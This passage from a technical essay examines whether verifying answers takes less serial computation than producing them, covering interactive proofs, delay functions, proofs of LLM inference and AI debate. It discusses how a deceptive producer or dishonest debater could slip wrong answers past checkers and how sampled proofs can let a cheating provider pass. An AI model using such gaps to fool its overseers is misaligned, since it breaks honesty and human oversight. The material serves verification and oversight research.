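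Wentworth replied that a producer may be working against the checker. It could look for wrong answers that seem clear, and the checker would have no reason to send them back. This is a serious problem for people and language models that rely on their impression of a program. It doesn't affect the rule about loops, because every program that passes does halt. So the dispute is about whether such reliable rules exist for the tasks people want to delegate, and whether they leave enough acceptable answers.

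The first commenter held that hidden flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out. He had looked at entries from a contest for deceptive code and thought laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks after an explanation. Wentworth answered that nobody would notice the most successful deceptions, so their absence from such collections is weak evidence. The commenter replied that researchers can test this where the truth is available, for instance by running an alleged attack on software. Such a test can confirm that a flaw exists, but a third participant pointed out that it is much harder to confirm that no flaws remain.

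### Many correct answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare producing an answer to throwing a dart at a board that represents the set of correct answers. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may be difficult to trace.

They make the first half of this precise with a simple procedure: pick a random candidate, check it, and repeat until one passes. If S is the number of possible answers and A the number of correct ones, then

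expected number of checks = S / A

The search takes 3,233 checks if only one of 3,233 candidates is correct, but four if a quarter of the candidates are correct, however long the answers are.

Solving with this procedure takes at least as much computation as checking, because the procedure calls the checker at least once. Solving takes less computation than checking when the producer can output a kind of answer that is certain to be correct, such as a program with no loops, and so needs no checker. A general checker still has to classify every candidate, including those near the boundary between correct and incorrect.

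Having more correct answers doesn't always make it harder to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandak and colleagues give the example of naming an odd number. Half of all whole numbers are correct answers, and the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is odd.

### Verifier's law

Wei uses the gap between solving and checking to predict which tasks AI will learn. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

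- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, as well as passed or failed.

The law concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and scores solutions to problems such as fitting eleven equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon.

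Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from AI's results on them how much verifiability matters.

Chandak and colleagues measured how much an answer key helps a model grade answers to difficult mathematics questions. They scored each model on its agreement with the correct grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key.

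The law doesn't distinguish work from serial depth, so we can't infer from it whether more processors would speed up a slow check. Checking many solutions at once doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. A deep check would slow down every round of training that depended on its score, but training could still be practical. If the model takes an hour to produce an answer and the checker takes another hour, each round lasts about twice as long as it would with an instant check.

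## Checking an answer that comes with its working

When a solver provides every step of a calculation, the checker can test all the steps at the same time, since each step and the one it depends on are already written down. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that checking is a long serial task, because it applies even to calculations that nobody can speed up with parallel computing.

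### Testing every link at once

Five processors can check the squaring chain 5, 25, 625, 2665, 2557, 1123 in parallel, each testing one link. The total work is the same as for the solver, but the serial depth is one squaring plus three rounds of two-input gates to combine the results.

Testing the links separately is enough, because if a number is right and the link after it holds, the next number is right too. The checker must also confirm that the chain starts at 5 and has five links, since a chain that stopped after four squarings would pass every other test.

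Suppose the solver makes a mistake in the third squaring, writes 2666, and squares correctly from there. The chain becomes 5, 25, 625, 2666, 1422, 1459. The final answer is wrong, but four of the five links are correct. Testing one link at random would miss the error 80% of the time, and almost always in a chain of a million links with one error. So the checker has to test every link, and the total work doesn't shrink.

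Fabrot's processor took more than three years to do the 80 trillion squarings in the MIT time-lock puzzle. A million such processors could check every squaring in under two minutes if they had the full working, but they would be hardly faster than one processor if they had only the final value.

The full working would fill about 20 million gigabytes, but the checkers don't need all of it. They could use a million values spaced evenly along the chain, which fit into about a quarter of a gigabyte. Each processor would redo the 80 million squarings between two neighboring values, which takes the same two minutes. If a solver takes T steps and records k evenly spaced values, and there is a processor for each stretch, then

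depth of checking ≈ T / k

### The table of machine states

The same method works for any calculation. The Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. At each step the head follows a fixed list of rules and moves by at most one cell. Recording the whole tape and the head's position after each step gives a table with one row per step. Such a table appears in the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, which established in the early 1970s that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is among the hardest problems in NP.

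Each cell in the table depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above, so a checker can test every cell at the same time. It can also confirm that the first row contains the question and that the last row contains the claimed result. Rule 110, the row of on-off cells whose future is P-complete to predict, is an especially simple case because its history is already a table of this kind. Checking a written history of 1,000 steps and 1,000 cells takes a million tests, which can all run at once.

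For a Turing machine, checking the table can take more total work than producing it. The machine changes at most one cell per step, but the checker compares every cell in every row. A million-step run requires up to a trillion comparisons.

Constant-depth circuits can therefore check suitable supporting information for every problem in NP, a result that Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2012) describe as folklore among theorists in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*. These circuits need only AND, OR and NOT gates, and the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. This class of circuits, called AC0, is weaker than TC0. As Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013) note in *Small Depth Proof Systems*, an AC0 circuit can't tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, but it can check whether a proposed assignment satisfies a formula.

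In principle, a one-pass judge with the right weights could check the complete table of any polynomial-time calculation. If it received only the answer to a P-complete question, it could not check that answer with any weights unless TC0 contained all of P.

### Checkers that read only a few bits

Beyersdorff and colleagues asked whether even weaker circuits could do the checking, with constant depth and only a fixed number of inputs per gate. With two-input gates, an output bit after d layers can depend on at most 2^d input bits. Such a circuit can't combine a long list of verdicts into one, which the usual kind of checker must do.

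In their proof systems, the circuit instead takes a proposed proof and outputs a statement. That statement must be true whatever the proposed proof contains, and every true statement must have some proof that produces it.

One example is a P-complete version of the circuit value problem in which the gates sit on a square grid and the wires run only north or east. The proof lists the behavior of every gate and a value for every wire. Wherever a gate's behavior disagrees with the values on its wires, the proof system changes one entry in the gate's description so that they match. It then outputs the corrected gates, the inputs and the final value. A correct proof leaves the circuit unchanged, while a faulty one yields a true statement about a different circuit. Each repair involves only one gate and its wires, so the system can make all the repairs at once.

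Reaching a verdict still requires comparing the output with the original question, which takes either one AND gate with many inputs or a number of rounds of two-input gates that grows with the logarithm of the length. The result shows that the step-by-step part of the check can be extremely local, but not that the complete check can be as shallow.

Some much easier problems have no such system:

| Strings to produce | Difficulty of deciding | Constant-depth system with small gates? |
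|---|---|---|
| An even number of ones | In TC0 but not AC0 | Yes |
| Correctly evaluated grid circuits | P-complete | Yes |
| Satisfiable formulas, suitably encoded | NP-complete | Yes |
| Exactly one 1 | In AC0 | No |
| A majority of ones | One threshold gate | No |

"Exactly one 1" fails because the depth it needs grows with n. Suppose each output bit depends on at most c bits of the proof, and choose the proof at random. Each output bit must be 1 for at least one setting of its c proof bits, so it is 1 with probability at least 1/2^c. Exactly one of the n output bits is always 1, so these probabilities add up to 1, and n can't be larger than 2^c. Since c is at most 2^d, the depth d must be at least log2(log2 n).

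The minimum depth grows very slowly with the length of the string, and is only five layers for a million bits. Krebs and colleagues proved that a depth proportional to log log n is enough for majority and for every set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. The exceptions therefore do little to support the serial claim, and they don't apply to a language model, whose attention can draw on the whole text at once.

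### Deduction as a path in a graph

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies parallel checking to logical arguments. It represents an argument as a path through a graph whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose arrows are valid inferences. Solving the problem means finding a path from the premises to the conclusion. A circuit can check a proposed path by looking up all its arrows in parallel and combining the results with one AND gate, so checking is in TC0.

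Finding a path is harder than checking one, and how much harder depends on the kind of graph. In an ordinary graph, a point is reached if an arrow leads to it from any other reached point. Deciding whether a path exists in such a graph is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Finding a path is therefore outside TC0 unless TC0 contains NL.

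This doesn't mean the task needs a long serial computation, because a parallel computer can work out which points are within one step of each other, then two, four, eight and so on. About twenty rounds cover paths of a million steps. Feng and colleagues state that this version is also beyond TC1, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows with log n, unless NL equals TC1. That is a mistake, because the doubling method shows that NL lies inside TC1.

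In the other kind of graph, some points count as reached only when all their premises have been reached, as when a conclusion needs two lemmas. Finding a derivation in such a graph is P-hard, so it is inherently serial if TC is smaller than P. However, the proof that checking is in TC0 covers only single paths, and a path doesn't show that the other premises hold. The solver can easily fix this by listing the conclusions in order, so that the checker can test in parallel whether all the premises of each conclusion appear earlier in the list.

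The theorem's more important assumption is that the model can check whether an inference is valid by looking it up, because either the prompt lists all the arrows or the model has memorized them. This fits a logic puzzle with stated rules, but in a mathematical argument, deciding whether one line follows from another may itself take a long calculation.

Feng and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a method that trains small models on their own answers and sets the size of most updates using the group's combined answer. Their experiments don't test the theorem. The models that act as verifiers score a solution by the probability they assign to its tokens; they don't check individual inferences. But scoring a finished text this way does take only one parallel pass.

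### Re-running a model in one pass

A language model has to write its tokens one at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass because every token that attention needs is already available.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to networks in which strangers rent out computers to run language models. A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer requested. To catch this, other computers run the requested model over the prompt and the finished output together, then compare its internal states with those the provider recorded.

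In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token output, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the checking pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. Wang and colleagues put checking at about 1% of generation, but neither these timings nor their own formula for the ratio supports that figure. The formula, prompt length divided by total length, gives 80% for this test.

The checker's advantage is lower serial depth. Generation and checking take similar amounts of work, since each sends about 640 tokens through the network. But the provider has to generate the 128 output tokens one after another, while the checker can process them all at once. The recorded states, like the evenly spaced values in the squaring chain, can reduce the wait further, because one computer can recompute the first block of layers while another starts from that block's recorded output.

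Different chips round numbers differently, so the comparison has to allow for small discrepancies. When two kinds of hardware ran the same model, 1,240 of 3,584 internal values matched exactly. When the provider's version stored its numbers less precisely, only 29 matched exactly.

Matching states show that the requested model processed the text. However, a dishonest provider could save compute by generating the text with a smaller model, then running the requested model over it once to obtain the right states. VeriLLM therefore also compares the published tokens with those that the recomputed states predict. Together, these checks give good evidence of which model generated the text.

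Re-running a model can show that it wrote a text, but not that the text is true. If the requested model wrote that five squarings give 1124, an honest re-run would confirm only that it wrote this. A re-run confirms the answer itself only if someone already knows that the model follows a correct procedure. Li and colleagues' construction for evaluating circuits does, since each token it writes is the correct value of one gate. For an ordinary language model, a checker has to test the claims themselves.

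### Skipped steps

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that learn to check written reasoning one step at a time. For each step, the judge reads the problem and the reasoning up to and including that step, then decides whether the step is valid. It needs to be right only when all the earlier steps are valid. This is enough to find the first error, and the decisions can run in parallel because none depends on the verdict on an earlier step.

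The method assumes, as Balcan and colleagues state, that a judge can check each step from the problem and the preceding steps. This assumption is often hard to meet when the working is written in ordinary language. A writer may replace several pages of algebra with "a routine calculation gives", and the checker then has to do the calculation.

Suppose a solution contains the line "squaring 5 a million times modulo 3233 gives 2557", with no working for that step. The earlier argument about short answers then applies to this line. If the checker doesn't know the factors of 3233, checking the line takes essentially the same serial depth as computing it, and the rest of the solution's working doesn't reduce that depth.

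With enough processors, a checker can work on every line at once, so the whole check takes as long as the line that covers the most serial steps. Suppose a solver presents a million-step calculation in 1,000 lines. If each line covers 1,000 steps, the check takes the time of 1,000 steps. If one line covers half the calculation, the check takes the time of half a million, however detailed the other lines are. A one-pass judge might therefore handle complete working well but fail on a shorter version of the same solution, and adding more parallel votes wouldn't reliably fix this.

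Some omissions are harmless. For example, a solver can state the two factors of a large number without describing the search that found them, because a checker can verify them by multiplying. A checker can also ask for missing steps, which may take little extra effort to write down if the solver has already computed them.

Long working also makes a false alarm more likely, even when nothing is missing. Suppose a judge is right about each step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will accept a flawless 100-step solution only 37% of the time, because it has 100 chances to raise a false alarm. Taking the majority of three independent votes on each step raises this to 97%, and takes three times the work but hardly any more depth. The real improvement could be much smaller, because votes from the same model often share the same mistakes. Balcan and colleagues treat false alarms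 as the less harmful kind of error in many settings, because the solver can try again. If the judge accepts a faulty step, later steps may build on it.

### When only one chain is acceptable

Checking the working can sometimes be equivalent to producing it. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider problems with exactly one acceptable chain of steps. Their verifier accepts a partial chain only if the acceptable chain begins with it.

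Anyone who has such a verifier can solve the problem by trying every possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then every possible second step, and so on. If there are S possible steps at each stage and the chain has T steps, this takes at most S × T calls to the verifier. Conversely, anyone who can generate the acceptable chain can check a proposed one by comparing the two. When S is small, an efficient method for either task therefore gives an efficient method for the other.

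The squaring chain fits this description because each remainder has one correct successor. Testing every possible remainder with a verifier for single links would find all five values in at most 5 × 3,233 = 16,165 calls. Squaring the numbers is easier, but the example shows that the verifier contains all the information needed to generate the chain.

The equivalence holds for total work but not for serial depth. A solver using this method can try all the candidates for one step at the same time, but it can't start the next step until it knows which candidate passed, so it needs T rounds. A checker with the finished chain can make all T calls in one round, so even here, checking the working can be much faster than producing it.

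The verifier in this result is also unusually strict, because it must reject even a logically valid step that isn't part of the one acceptable chain. An ordinary verifier of mathematical arguments accepts any valid step, including a useless one, so its verdicts don't lead a solver to the answer.

Balcan and colleagues show that the equivalence fails when a verifier guarantees only to reject wrong finished chains. Take a logical formula that exactly one true/false assignment satisfies, and let each step set one variable. The finished assignment is easy to check, but a verifier that waits until the end gives the solver no guidance. No efficient randomized method can then find the assignment for every such formula unless RP = NP, which most theorists doubt. Even a verifier that judges every step doesn't help if a single step can set all n variables, because the solver would have 2^n candidates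 to try.

### Certificate length and checking time

Complete working is often much longer than the answer, which raises the question of how much extra information a faster check requires. Kaptein (2025), in *A Verifier Hierarchy*, offers a lower limit for yes-or-no questions. If solving takes at least f steps, and a checker with a b-bit certificate takes g steps, then, ignoring constant factors,

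b ≥ log2(f / g)

A solver can try all 2^b certificates in turn, which takes about 2^b × g steps. If this were less than f, then f would not be the minimum. Each additional bit can therefore at most halve the checking time.

Kaptein also compares two checkers with certificates of different lengths. The published proof assumes that the longer certificate begins with a valid certificate for the other checker, which need not be true. The result still holds without this assumption, because a checker can take the first part of the longer certificate and try every possible ending.

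The examples are less sound. By Kaptein's definition, f must be a lower limit on the steps any method needs. But in one example, deciding whether one string is a rotation of another, Kaptein sets f to the n² steps a naive method takes. Kaptein acknowledges in a footnote that a known method takes about n steps, roughly as many as checking with the certificate, so the formula gives no useful minimum. The other main example, finding a repeated pattern in a string, has the same flaw.

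Kaptein also argues that certificates for satisfiable formulas must grow in proportion to the number of variables. This follows from the trade-off only if the exponential time hypothesis is true.

The formula also gives only a minimum number of bits, and a checker may need far more. Reducing the check of the MIT puzzle from 80 trillion squarings to one would require at least 46 bits, but the theorem gives no reason to think that 46 well-chosen bits would be enough.

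Kaptein measures time on a machine that performs one step at a time. Having the full working of the squaring chain saves no time on such a machine, which still has to test all 80 trillion links. The working saves time only when many processors share the testing.

For serial depth, the earlier bound for short answers applies, with the certificate in place of the answer:

depth of solving ≤ depth of checking + b

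A certificate of b bits can save only about b rounds if b is at most a fixed multiple of log n. So a certificate must be longer than that to let an inherently serial yes-or-no question be checked in few rounds. The complete working is long enough, but checking it takes at least as much total work as computing the answer. Reducing the total work as well requires a specially built proof, which can be much shorter than the working.

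## Proof protocols that make a long computation quick to check

A specially built proof reduces the total work of checking by making errors easier to find. In a full record of the calculation, one wrong step among a million correct ones is easy to miss. A solver can prevent this by encoding the calculation as polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a single error changes the values at almost every point, and a few random tests are enough to find it.

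### Questioning the solver about a sum

In an interactive proof, the checker sends the solver a series of random challenges. An honest solver can always convince the checker, but a dishonest one has only a small chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, however much computing power it has.

The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990. Suppose the solver claims that the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 5 add up to 39. Label the four numbers with pairs of bits, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The polynomial

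V(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy

gives the right number at each label, and it also has values at every other point. Theorists call it the low-degree extension of the data. With all arithmetic done modulo 101, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The solver adds V² over both values of y and sends the result as a polynomial in x, which is 5 + 16x + 13x². The checker sets x to 0 and 1, gets 5 and 34, and confirms that they add up to 39.
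2. The checker picks a random x, say 10. The polynomial equals 51 there, so the solver must now show that V(10, 0)² + V(10, 1)² is 51.
3. The solver sends V(10, y)² as a polynomial in y, which is 37 + 58y + 20y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 37 and 14, which add up to 51.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, where the polynomial equals 9. It works out from the original data that V(10, 7) is 98, and confirms that 98² leaves 9.

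If the solver had claimed 40, it would have had to send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the false polynomial and the true one differ at the checker's random x at least 99 times in 101. When they differ, the solver must defend another false claim in the next round. Practical systems choose x from far more than 101 numbers, which makes the chance of accepting a false claim negligible.

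For 2^k numbers, the protocol takes k rounds, and the checker needs the data only for the last step. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) applies the idea to cloud databases, where this sum of squares is a standard query. The checker can compute its one value of V as the data streams past, so it need not store the data. Without a helper, computing the sum exactly would take memory proportional to the number of possible items.

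### The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this method from one sum to a whole circuit. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Number the layers from the output down, and let V_i be the low-degree extension of the values in layer i. Then

V_i(z) = Σ [ add(z, b, c) × (V_{i+1}(b) + V_{i+1}(c)) + mult(z, b, c) × V_{i+1}(b) × V_{i+1}(c) ]

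where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the next layer down. The function add is 1 if gate z adds the values of b and c, and 0 otherwise, while mult does the same for multiplication. Both also extend to polynomials.

The solver first states the output, and the checker uses it to compute V_0 at a random point. A sum-check turns this into claims about V_1 at two random points. To merge the two claims, the solver sends the values of V_1 along the line through both points, and the checker picks a random point on that line. They now have one claim about layer 1, and they repeat the procedure for each layer. The last claim is about the input, which the checker has.

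*The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (Naor, Parter and Yogev, 2018) states that the checker's main work is this final evaluation of the input's polynomial, and that the number of rounds is proportional to the circuit's depth. The checker must also evaluate add and mult quickly, so the circuit's wiring has to follow a regular pattern.

A layer with w gates takes about 2 × log2(w) rounds. A trillion gates arranged in 40 equal layers therefore take about 70 rounds per layer, or 2,800 in total. If the same gates form a single chain, the checker has to go through a trillion layers. The protocol therefore saves the most on shallow calculations, which many processors could have shared anyway, and saves nothing on the 80 trillion squarings of the MIT puzzle.

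The exchange is also serial, because each challenge must wait for the previous reply. The usual remedy, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, replaces the checker's random choices with the output of a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its input into a short string. The solver computes each challenge by hashing the messages so far, then sends the whole exchange at once. The checker can then test all the rounds in parallel, as it can when given the complete working, but must assume that the solver can't exploit any pattern in the hash function.

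### Long calculations that use little memory

In a protocol that Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum published in 2016, the work of checking a computation depends on how much memory the computation uses instead of on its depth. The protocol suits the squaring chain, which stores only the current value and a count.

The solver records the calculation's state at evenly spaced steps, which divides it into k shorter calculations. Checking each separately would save no work, but Reingold and his co-authors found a way to check all k together with much less than k times the work of checking one. They built a proof for the whole calculation by applying this method repeatedly, starting with very short stretches.

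For a fixed number of rounds, the checker's running time, excluding reading the input, is a small power of the number of steps T multiplied by a power of the memory used. More rounds make the power of T smaller. The guarantee holds against a solver with unlimited computing power. So when the solver answers the checker's questions, the strong form of the serial claim fails for long calculations that use little memory, even if nobody can speed up the calculation itself.

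A long calculation that is deep and uses a lot of memory may fit neither protocol. There is reason to doubt that any interactive proof covers every such case. A computer with little memory could go through all possible exchanges one at a time, reusing the same space, and work out whether the best possible solver would convince the checker. Any problem with short interactive proofs can therefore be solved in little memory, though perhaps very slowly. Most theorists doubt that every problem in P can be solved in so little memory.

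### Short proofs and what they assume

Protocols that work for any long calculation give a weaker guarantee. False proofs exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Many of these protocols build on probabilistically checkable proofs. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen et al., 2022) explains that a solver can encode any proof so that a checker needs to read only a constant number of places in it. The encoded proof is longer than the calculation, so the checker would save no work if the solver sent all of it. In Kilian's 1992 protocol, the solver instead hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains. The solver sends that value first, then reveals only the entries the checker asks for. This is safe if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise, the solver could change an entry after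 learning which ones the checker wanted.

A newer family of protocols relies on the assumption that learning with errors is hard. This problem involves solving many linear equations that contain small random errors. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) gives proofs of this kind for deterministic calculations of T steps. The length of a proof depends only on log T and the chosen level of security, and the time to check it is about the proof's length multiplied by the input's length. Learning with errors is one of the lattice problems that Aaronson's quantum result concerns, so progress there could weaken the assumption.

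The solver can update the proof after every step without storing the calculation's history, so the proof is ready when a long serial calculation ends. The checker's work and serial depth grow with log T, where T is the number of steps in the calculation.

### Verifiable delay functions

A verifiable delay function is a calculation designed to be slow and serial to carry out but fast to check. In a public lottery, for example, the organizers fix the input at a deadline, and computing the winning number from it takes hours, so nobody can learn the result in time to influence the input.

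Wesolowski's proof, published in 2018, applies to the squaring chain. Squaring 5 five times modulo 3233 raises it to the power 2^5 = 32.

1. The solver announces the answer, 1123.
2. The checker picks a random prime, here 7.
3. The solver divides 32 by 7, which gives 32 = 4 × 7 + 4. It raises 5 to the quotient and sends 5^4 = 625 as the proof.
4. The checker works out the remainder, which is also 4, and tests whether 625^7 × 5^4 = 1123 modulo 3233.

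The test succeeds, since 625^7 leaves a remainder of 876, and 876 × 625 is 547,500, which leaves 1123. It works because 625^7 is 5^28, and multiplying by 625, which is 5^4, gives 5^32.

Checking five squarings saves no work, because the check takes about seven multiplications. For T squarings, the checker first finds the remainder when 2^T is divided by the prime, which takes about log2 T short steps with numbers no larger than the prime. The checker then raises two numbers to powers no larger than the prime, which has about 256 bits in a typical design. This takes roughly 770 multiplications, whatever T is. Fabrot's processor needed more than three years to do 80 trillion squarings. At its average pace, the check would take about a thousandth of a second. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the proof is a single 256-byte number.

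The solver must still do all the squarings before it can produce the proof. Producing the proof takes less work than the squarings if the solver has stored some intermediate values, and several processors can share that work.

The checker must not reveal the prime until the solver has announced an answer. A solver who knew the prime would be 7 could choose 2 as the proof, compute 2^7 × 5^4 = 2408, and announce 2408 as the answer. In the non-interactive version, a hash of the question and the answer determines the prime.

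Someone who knows the factors of the modulus can cheat even without knowing the prime in advance. For the false answer 1124, the cheat needs a number whose seventh power, multiplied by 5^4, gives 1124. The factors 61 and 53 make it easy to find such a root, which is 847. Wesolowski's proof therefore assumes that nobody can compute roots of this kind, in addition to the assumption that squaring is serial. (One exception is harmless. If 1123 passes with the proof 625, then −1123 passes with −625, so real protocols treat a number and its negative as the same answer.)

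Users of such a modulus have to trust that whoever created it destroyed the primes. Other versions replace the modulus with a class group, a mathematical structure that needs no secret. In *PoSME*, Condrey (2026) points out the separate limitation that faster arithmetic hardware shortens the delay, as it did for the second team to solve the MIT puzzle.

### Why hashing alone is not enough

A chain of hashes is also slow and serial, and it needs no secret primes. But theorists have shown that hashing alone can't provide a verifiable delay function in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as returning a fresh random value for each new input.

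In 2020 Mahmoody, Smith and Wu ruled out such functions if only one answer to each question can ever pass the check. Suppose a checker queries the box q times. An attacker who wants the answer quickly can work in rounds, each time imagining a box that matches everything learned so far and finding an answer and proof that would pass with that box. The attacker then sends the real box, all at once, the q queries that the checker would make to check them.

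If the real and imagined boxes don't conflict on any question that matters, one could combine them into a single box with which both the true answer and the attacker's answer pass. Only one answer can pass, so the two must be the same. If the boxes do conflict, the attacker has just learned the real reply to one of the q questions involved in checking the true answer, which can happen at most q times. After 2q + 1 rounds, most of its candidates are therefore correct. Within this model,

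rounds needed to solve ≤ 2q + 1

so a quick check always implies a quick solution.

Also in 2020, Döttling, Garg, Malavolta and Vasudevan ruled out functions that an honest solver can finish in barely more than the minimum delay. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan later extended the main result to functions for which other answers would also pass the check but are too hard to find.

These theorems count only queries to the box. The attacker's imagining could take longer than the age of the universe, so the theorems don't provide a practical way to shorten a chain of real hashes. They also don't rule out short cryptographic proofs about such a chain, because those proofs use the hash function's actual code. Nor do they rule out the fast check for repeated squaring, because it relies on the algebra of powers.

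Proofs of sequential work can also be checked quickly, because they don't require a unique answer. The solver commits to a record of all its steps, and the checker tests a random sample. In Condrey's design, checking a sample of 128 steps takes about 6 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the proof is about 8 MB. A sample can show that the solver did most of the steps, but the final value may still be wrong.

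### Proving what a language model computed

Woodcock and colleagues found in 2022 that systems for proving computations could handle only fairly small ones, mainly because producing a proof took so many computing resources. By late 2026 developers had produced proofs for runs of language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a particular model, then prove that this model produced each response. The purpose is to rule out the kind of substitution that VeriLLM checks for. The table's figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, are quoted in *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Those for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The other two rows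 cover Sable itself and the sampled proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times can't be used to rank them.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | A complete run | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | About 21 s | About 18.8 MB |
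| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A 4,096-token text, including all generated tokens | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Sampled proofs | Llama-2-70B | 5 of the run's 163 parts | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.34 MiB |

Proving takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

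Checking isn't always faster than running the model again. Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds on a graphics processor to read a prompt of 4,080 tokens and generate 16 more. Checking the proof took 18.8 seconds, though it used only a single core of an ordinary processor and didn't need the model's weights. Most of that time was spent running slow general-purpose code, and Solberg estimates that a fully optimized checker would need a few seconds.

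The comparison changes if the model writes most of the text itself. Solberg reports that the work needed for a proof depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model generated. At 37.4 milliseconds per token, generating 4,000 tokens would take about 150 seconds. Proving and checking together would then take less time than generating the text, because the prover can process the finished text in parallel. Checking time also grows more slowly than the length of the text, rising from 18.8 to 40.2 seconds for a sequence four times as long.

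Most of these systems can't prove runs of the usual version of a model, because its rounding varies with the hardware and the order of additions. They prove runs of a version that uses only whole numbers, so the provider must run that version. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

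Lim and Yong reduce the work of proving by proving only a sample of the run, without first encoding it so that one error spreads everywhere. Their 70-billion-parameter test always proved the first and last parts and chose three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 parts were wrong, the test would miss it more than 98% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also samples, but proves the model's ordinary arithmetic to within a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could get nearly half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large substitutions, such as using a cheaper model for a whole response. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

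Merbaum and colleagues avoid the computation needed to produce a proof by having the customer do more of the work. The server sends the results of all its matrix multiplications, and the customer's computer checks them and does the less demanding operations itself. For these checks, someone encodes each matrix once in advance, so that any error affects many entries of the encoded result and checking a few random entries reveals it. Freivalds' random test wouldn't help directly, because the server multiplies each matrix by a single list of numbers, and the test would take as much work as the multiplication. With the encoding, a laptop could obtain 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which it couldn't run itself. The customer still does some work for every token, and the server sends much more data than a short proof would contain.

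Woodcock and colleagues explain that these proofs show that the solver carried out the specified computation, not that the computation was the right one for the task. Like re-running a model, the proofs don't establish that its output is true. Song's guarantee also doesn't cover the truth of information from outside tools, or cases where the model itself cuts its reasoning short.

### Tasks that need human judgement

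Some tasks have steps that only a person can assess, such as whether a summary is fair. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which two AI systems argue about such a task before a judge with limited time. One debater sets out its reasoning in steps, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If the first debater wrote 2666 as the third value in the squaring chain and the other disputed it, the judge would need to do one squaring. If the disputed step is a human judgement, a person makes that one judgement. The honest debater does about as much work as the original task requires, even if its opponent has far more computing power.

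This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. A dishonest debater might divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that no one can tell which are wrong. The same three researchers addressed this problem in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. One system divides a claim into parts, and the other assigns each part a probability. The first then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low. The second system's probabilities can reflect doubt even if it can't find the exact error. The guarantee requires that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion, and it is unclear how many real arguments meet this condition.

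Goldwasser and Kalai study the same kind of task with only one solver. A single wrong judgement can change the result while every other step remains valid, so in general a checker can't use far fewer judgements than the solver did. Checking a random sample works if a false conclusion requires many wrong judgements. If at least a tenth must be wrong, for example, 50 random checks would miss them all only about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the people or databases consulted can digitally sign their replies so the checker doesn't need to consult them again. A signature shows who made a judgement, but the judgement may still be wrong.

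## Experiments that vary how long a judge reasons

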